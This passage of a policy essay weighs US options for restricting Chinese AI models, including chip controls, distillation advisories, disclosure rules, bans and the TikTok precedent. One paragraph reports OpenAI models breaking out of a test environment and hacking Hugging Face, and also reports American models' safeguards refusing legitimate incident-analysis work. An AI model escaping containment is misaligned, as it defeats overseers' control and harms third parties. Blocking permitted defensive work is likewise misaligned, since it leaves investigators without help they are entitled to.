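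Procurement rules protect government data and systems fairly well as long as contractors know which models they are using. The rules do little about the concern that Chinese models could influence public opinion on subjects such as Taiwan, because few people learn about those subjects from Pentagon contractors' software.

### The Entity List and chips

The Entity List names foreign organizations that can't receive certain American goods, software or technology without a license. It restricts what Americans send to a listed company but doesn't forbid them to use what the company makes. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025, under its older name, Zhipu. Seventeen months later, its GLM-5.2 model became one of the most successful Chinese models released in the United States, and American hosts could legally serve it.

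Treasury sanctions would go much further. Americans generally can't do business with a company under full blocking sanctions, so they would have to stop paying for its API. The effect on free downloads is less clear, because they involve no payment and perhaps no contact with the developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that both sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that some new listings seemed certain.

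The November rule closes a loophole in the older chip controls. A Chinese laboratory that rents Nvidia chips in a foreign data center never imports them, so a ban on shipments to China doesn't stop it. The new rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the rule slows Moonshot's releases as much as the company reportedly expects, the gap with American models should widen.

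More controls may follow soon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the 2027 defense bill on December 8. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and Congress was on track to pass it within days. The AI Overwatch Act, as first written, would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China much as it reviews arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, which would help against smuggling. Some smuggling has gone unpunished, according to Reuters.

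Chip controls have little effect on the Chinese models Americans already use, because those models run largely on American companies' chips. The controls may even encourage more open releases, since a lab short of chips can let other companies host its models.

### Action against distillation

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The administration planned to tell American laboratories what it knew about the methods and help them build defenses, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department began raising the matter with other governments.

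In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since late 2024. The agencies also described which models each company had targeted and how the companies disguised their requests (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*), which helps laboratories look for similar patterns in their own traffic. The advisory has no legal force, so American companies that use the six developers' models don't have to act on it.

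The agencies also wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. That seems exaggerated, because the alleged volumes of distilled data are tiny compared with a model's full training data, even if good examples have a disproportionate effect.

Distillation is hard to punish under existing law. A law from January 2023 provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal American trade secrets, but answers that Anthropic sells to the public are hardly secret. Breaking a company's terms of service is normally a matter for a private lawsuit. Representative Bill Huizenga therefore drafted a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organizations that improperly copy American models. The government would then have to consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or using emergency powers from a 1977 law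 against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

American data-labeling firms, which pay people to write and grade training examples, also sell to Chinese laboratories. The House committees cite a Forbes report that these sales bring in about $500 million a year. If distillation became harder, Chinese developers could buy more of this data. That would cost them more and might take longer, so action against distillation can still slow them down, but it can't make models that are already released less capable.

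### Disclosure and the "AI bill of materials"

The disclosure plan would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed it as a way to discourage the use of these models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In November it was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb said its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses its few Chinese models only through American providers.

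Using disclosure to shame companies poses a legal problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission once required some manufacturers to state on their websites that they had not found their products to be free of minerals that finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A federal appeals court struck down this requirement in 2015 because it made companies condemn their own products. A rule requiring companies to say "We use Qwen" might survive because that is a much plainer statement of fact, but if the rule's official purpose were to discourage the use of Qwen, that would help anyone who challenged it.

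A notice could help customers who care where a model comes from, such as the programmers who didn't know that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi. It probably wouldn't protect people from propaganda, since labeling a chatbot as Chinese didn't make it detectably less persuasive in the one experiment that tried it. A notice that names only the country would also give Airbnb's privately run copy of Qwen the same label as an app that sends every message to China.

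The House committees want something more detailed, an "AI bill of materials". Software companies already use bills of materials to list a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, every company using that component can tell it is affected. For Composer 2, the list would name Kimi as the base model and might describe Anysphere's further training. The committees also recommend a common standard for recording where models come from, according to Smalley.

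This would help most with the renamed models that worry the committees, but someone has to fill in the list honestly. A company that got a model from a supplier may not know the model's history. Distillation also makes that history harder to define. CTGT's distilled model, for example, was trained on DeepSeek's answers but didn't pick up its censorship. Leaving DeepSeek off the list would hide part of the model's origin, but including it may lead customers to reject the model for a slant it doesn't have.

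### Can the government create an American alternative?

According to the House committees, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking they had reviewed. In November, the two chairmen asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computers and to direct agencies to use those developers' products. They argued that government use would make private customers more confident.

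A House bill takes a more modest approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as both promoting American models and publicizing the dangers of Chinese ones. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to look for barriers to the use of American open models and coordinate with the companies that make those models, according to the office of Rep. Gabe Evans. The department would also publish a report on the risks of foreign adversaries' models, including censorship, weak safeguards and threats to personal data. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved the bill.

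Publicity alone won't make American models better. American enterprises have seldom chosen existing American open models, and a government report might not persuade them to accept worse results. Computing power is more useful. Renting 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 90 days at the late-November price would cost about $155 million. That is a lot for a startup, but only about 3% of the $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

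Good American open models would reduce dependence on China and give companies an alternative to models that repeat Beijing's version of Tiananmen. They wouldn't protect OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue, and they wouldn't solve misuse, since a criminal can strip the safeguards from an American open model just as from a Chinese one.

### What would a ban involve?

Washington has banned foreign software before. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, from selling its antivirus program in the United States or sending updates to existing customers. Antivirus software without updates soon becomes useless, so customers had a strong reason to replace it. A copy of GLM-5.2 needs no updates and will work as well in 2028 as it did when it was released, even if newer models outperform it.

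A ban would still change a lot. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would stop offering Chinese models, Hugging Face would presumably remove them, and large companies would obey. Smaller firms might keep using copies they already had. A company could also rename a model, or unknowingly buy a product that contained one. Criminals would ignore the ban. It would therefore do more to stop lawful uses such as Airbnb's than the hacking that worries security officials.

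The cost to American businesses would be moderate on average but very uneven. At the token shares and prices in Menlo's survey, moving all the Chinese models' work to closed models would raise the surveyed enterprises' spending on models by about 16%. The increase would be smaller if some of them moved to American open models or dropped the less valuable work. But Lindy, the startup that cut its costs by about 95% by switching from Claude to DeepSeek, would face a bill about 20 times as high if it went back at the same prices.

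An executive order might not be enough for a ban. The 1977 emergency powers law, which was the basis for the Kaspersky ban, doesn't let the president restrict the import of "informational materials". In 2020, federal courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly for that reason. Someone who shares model weights could make the same argument. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new law, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

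Courts have not settled whether publishing weights counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are more like a finished program in one respect, since nobody reads two trillion weights the way programmers read source code. But researchers do publish, study and modify weights as part of their work. A Chinese company operating abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who download or share its models do. *Lamont* protected an American's right to receive a Chinese magazine.

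### How far does the TikTok ruling carry over?

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*, from January 2025. A 2024 law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China could use the app to collect data on its 170 million American users and to secretly manipulate what they saw.

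The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but accepted the data argument and upheld the law without dissent. It found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it didn't have to decide whether fear of manipulation was enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not relied on the manipulation argument, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow.

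The ruling applies most clearly to apps such as DeepSeek's, which send what users type to a Chinese company. Congress would probably still need a new law, because the 2024 act mainly covers apps on which users can see one another's posts, and a private chatbot doesn't obviously fit. DeepSeek's app also has far fewer users than TikTok, so the government would have less data collection to cite.

A Chinese developer's API is a harder case because the developer receives data, but the American company using the API decides how much to send. A rule against sending personal information would deal with most of the danger and restrict much less than a ban on the API.

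The argument that won the TikTok case doesn't apply to downloaded weights, because the developer receives no data. The TikTok law's remedy, a forced sale, wouldn't work either. A new owner could control TikTok, but selling Moonshot to an American company wouldn't change the copies people already have. The government would have to justify a ban on the grounds of political slant or security. Courts are very suspicious of laws that suppress speech because of its viewpoint, so a ban based on slant would face much tougher review. A ban based on hijacking or insecure code would have a better chance, but judges would ask why the government couldn't set a security standard for every model instead.

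A law that survives in court also depends on the president's willingness to enforce it. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok ban after the ruling. Relations with Xi were improving in November 2026, so Trump might also postpone enforcing a ban on Kimi.

### Who would restrictions protect?

Critics say that official warnings about Chinese models would mainly shield American laboratories from cheaper rivals. There is some evidence of a commercial motive. Uren quotes an Axios source close to the Trump administration, who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobbied every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models. One anonymous source isn't proof, and people at the laboratories don't all agree. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in July that distillation couldn't explain away Kimi K3's performance.

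Companies that oppose restricting open models, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which signed the July 2026 open letter, also have commercial interests. A commercial interest doesn't disprove their argument about competition or Anthropic's accusations about distillation. CAISI's hijacking result matters to a bank building an agent, regardless of who profits if the bank chooses Claude.

A restriction's form is better evidence of its purpose than the lobbying is. If the aim is security, the government could publish the results of hijacking tests for American and Chinese models alike and bar any model that fails from sensitive work. The House committees recommend systematic testing and bills of materials, which would help customers judge a model on its merits. They also recommend barring Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, which would exclude even a model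 that passed every test. The ban is reasonable for a power grid, where a mistake could be disastrous and a test can't rule out a hidden trigger, but the argument for it is much weaker for a tool that sorts refund requests.

Uren opposes an outright ban because American companies have good reasons to use Chinese models. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines. It processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days, and no sensitive data left the company.

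### The June 2026 export controls

Hugging Face said it switched to a Chinese model because of a restriction on American ones. It is less clear whether the government's own restriction had the same effect. In June, export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline for more than two weeks. Around the same time, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which spread faster than any other model Vercel had tracked that year.

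The timing is consistent with Z.ai having gained customers because of Washington's controls, but doesn't prove it. GLM-5.2's combination of quality and price would have attracted customers even without the controls. Fable's customers could also still use other American models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and since they had been paying Fable's prices, they probably cared more about quality than saving money. Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter before the controls and remained so in late July, when Fable was available again. Kimi K3 also had a surge that month without help from the controls.

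Customer records could help show whether companies adopted GLM-5.2 because of the Fable outage or because of the model's price and quality. Suppose that 12% of companies that had relied on Fable began using GLM-5.2 in June, compared with 9% of similar companies that had never used Fable. The outage would then account for roughly 3 percentage points of the adoption among Fable's customers, and GLM-5.2's price and quality would account for most of the rest. If the former Fable customers went back in July, the outage's effect was temporary. Vercel's published figures don't divide customers this way.

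The controls may have had a slower effect by weakening businesses' trust that they could keep using American models. Businesses learned that a government decision could cut off an American model at short notice, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would keep running whatever Washington or Beijing did. A company that now keeps a Chinese model as a backup may send it very little work, so token counts would barely show the change.

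Restricting the best American models also offers less protection as open models improve. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that freely available models had already become extremely useful for many hacking tasks, which weakens the case for limiting models like Mythos because they could help attackers. By September, Anthropic itself was comparing GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview. Export controls can still give defenders a few extra months, but only if they have access to the restricted model.
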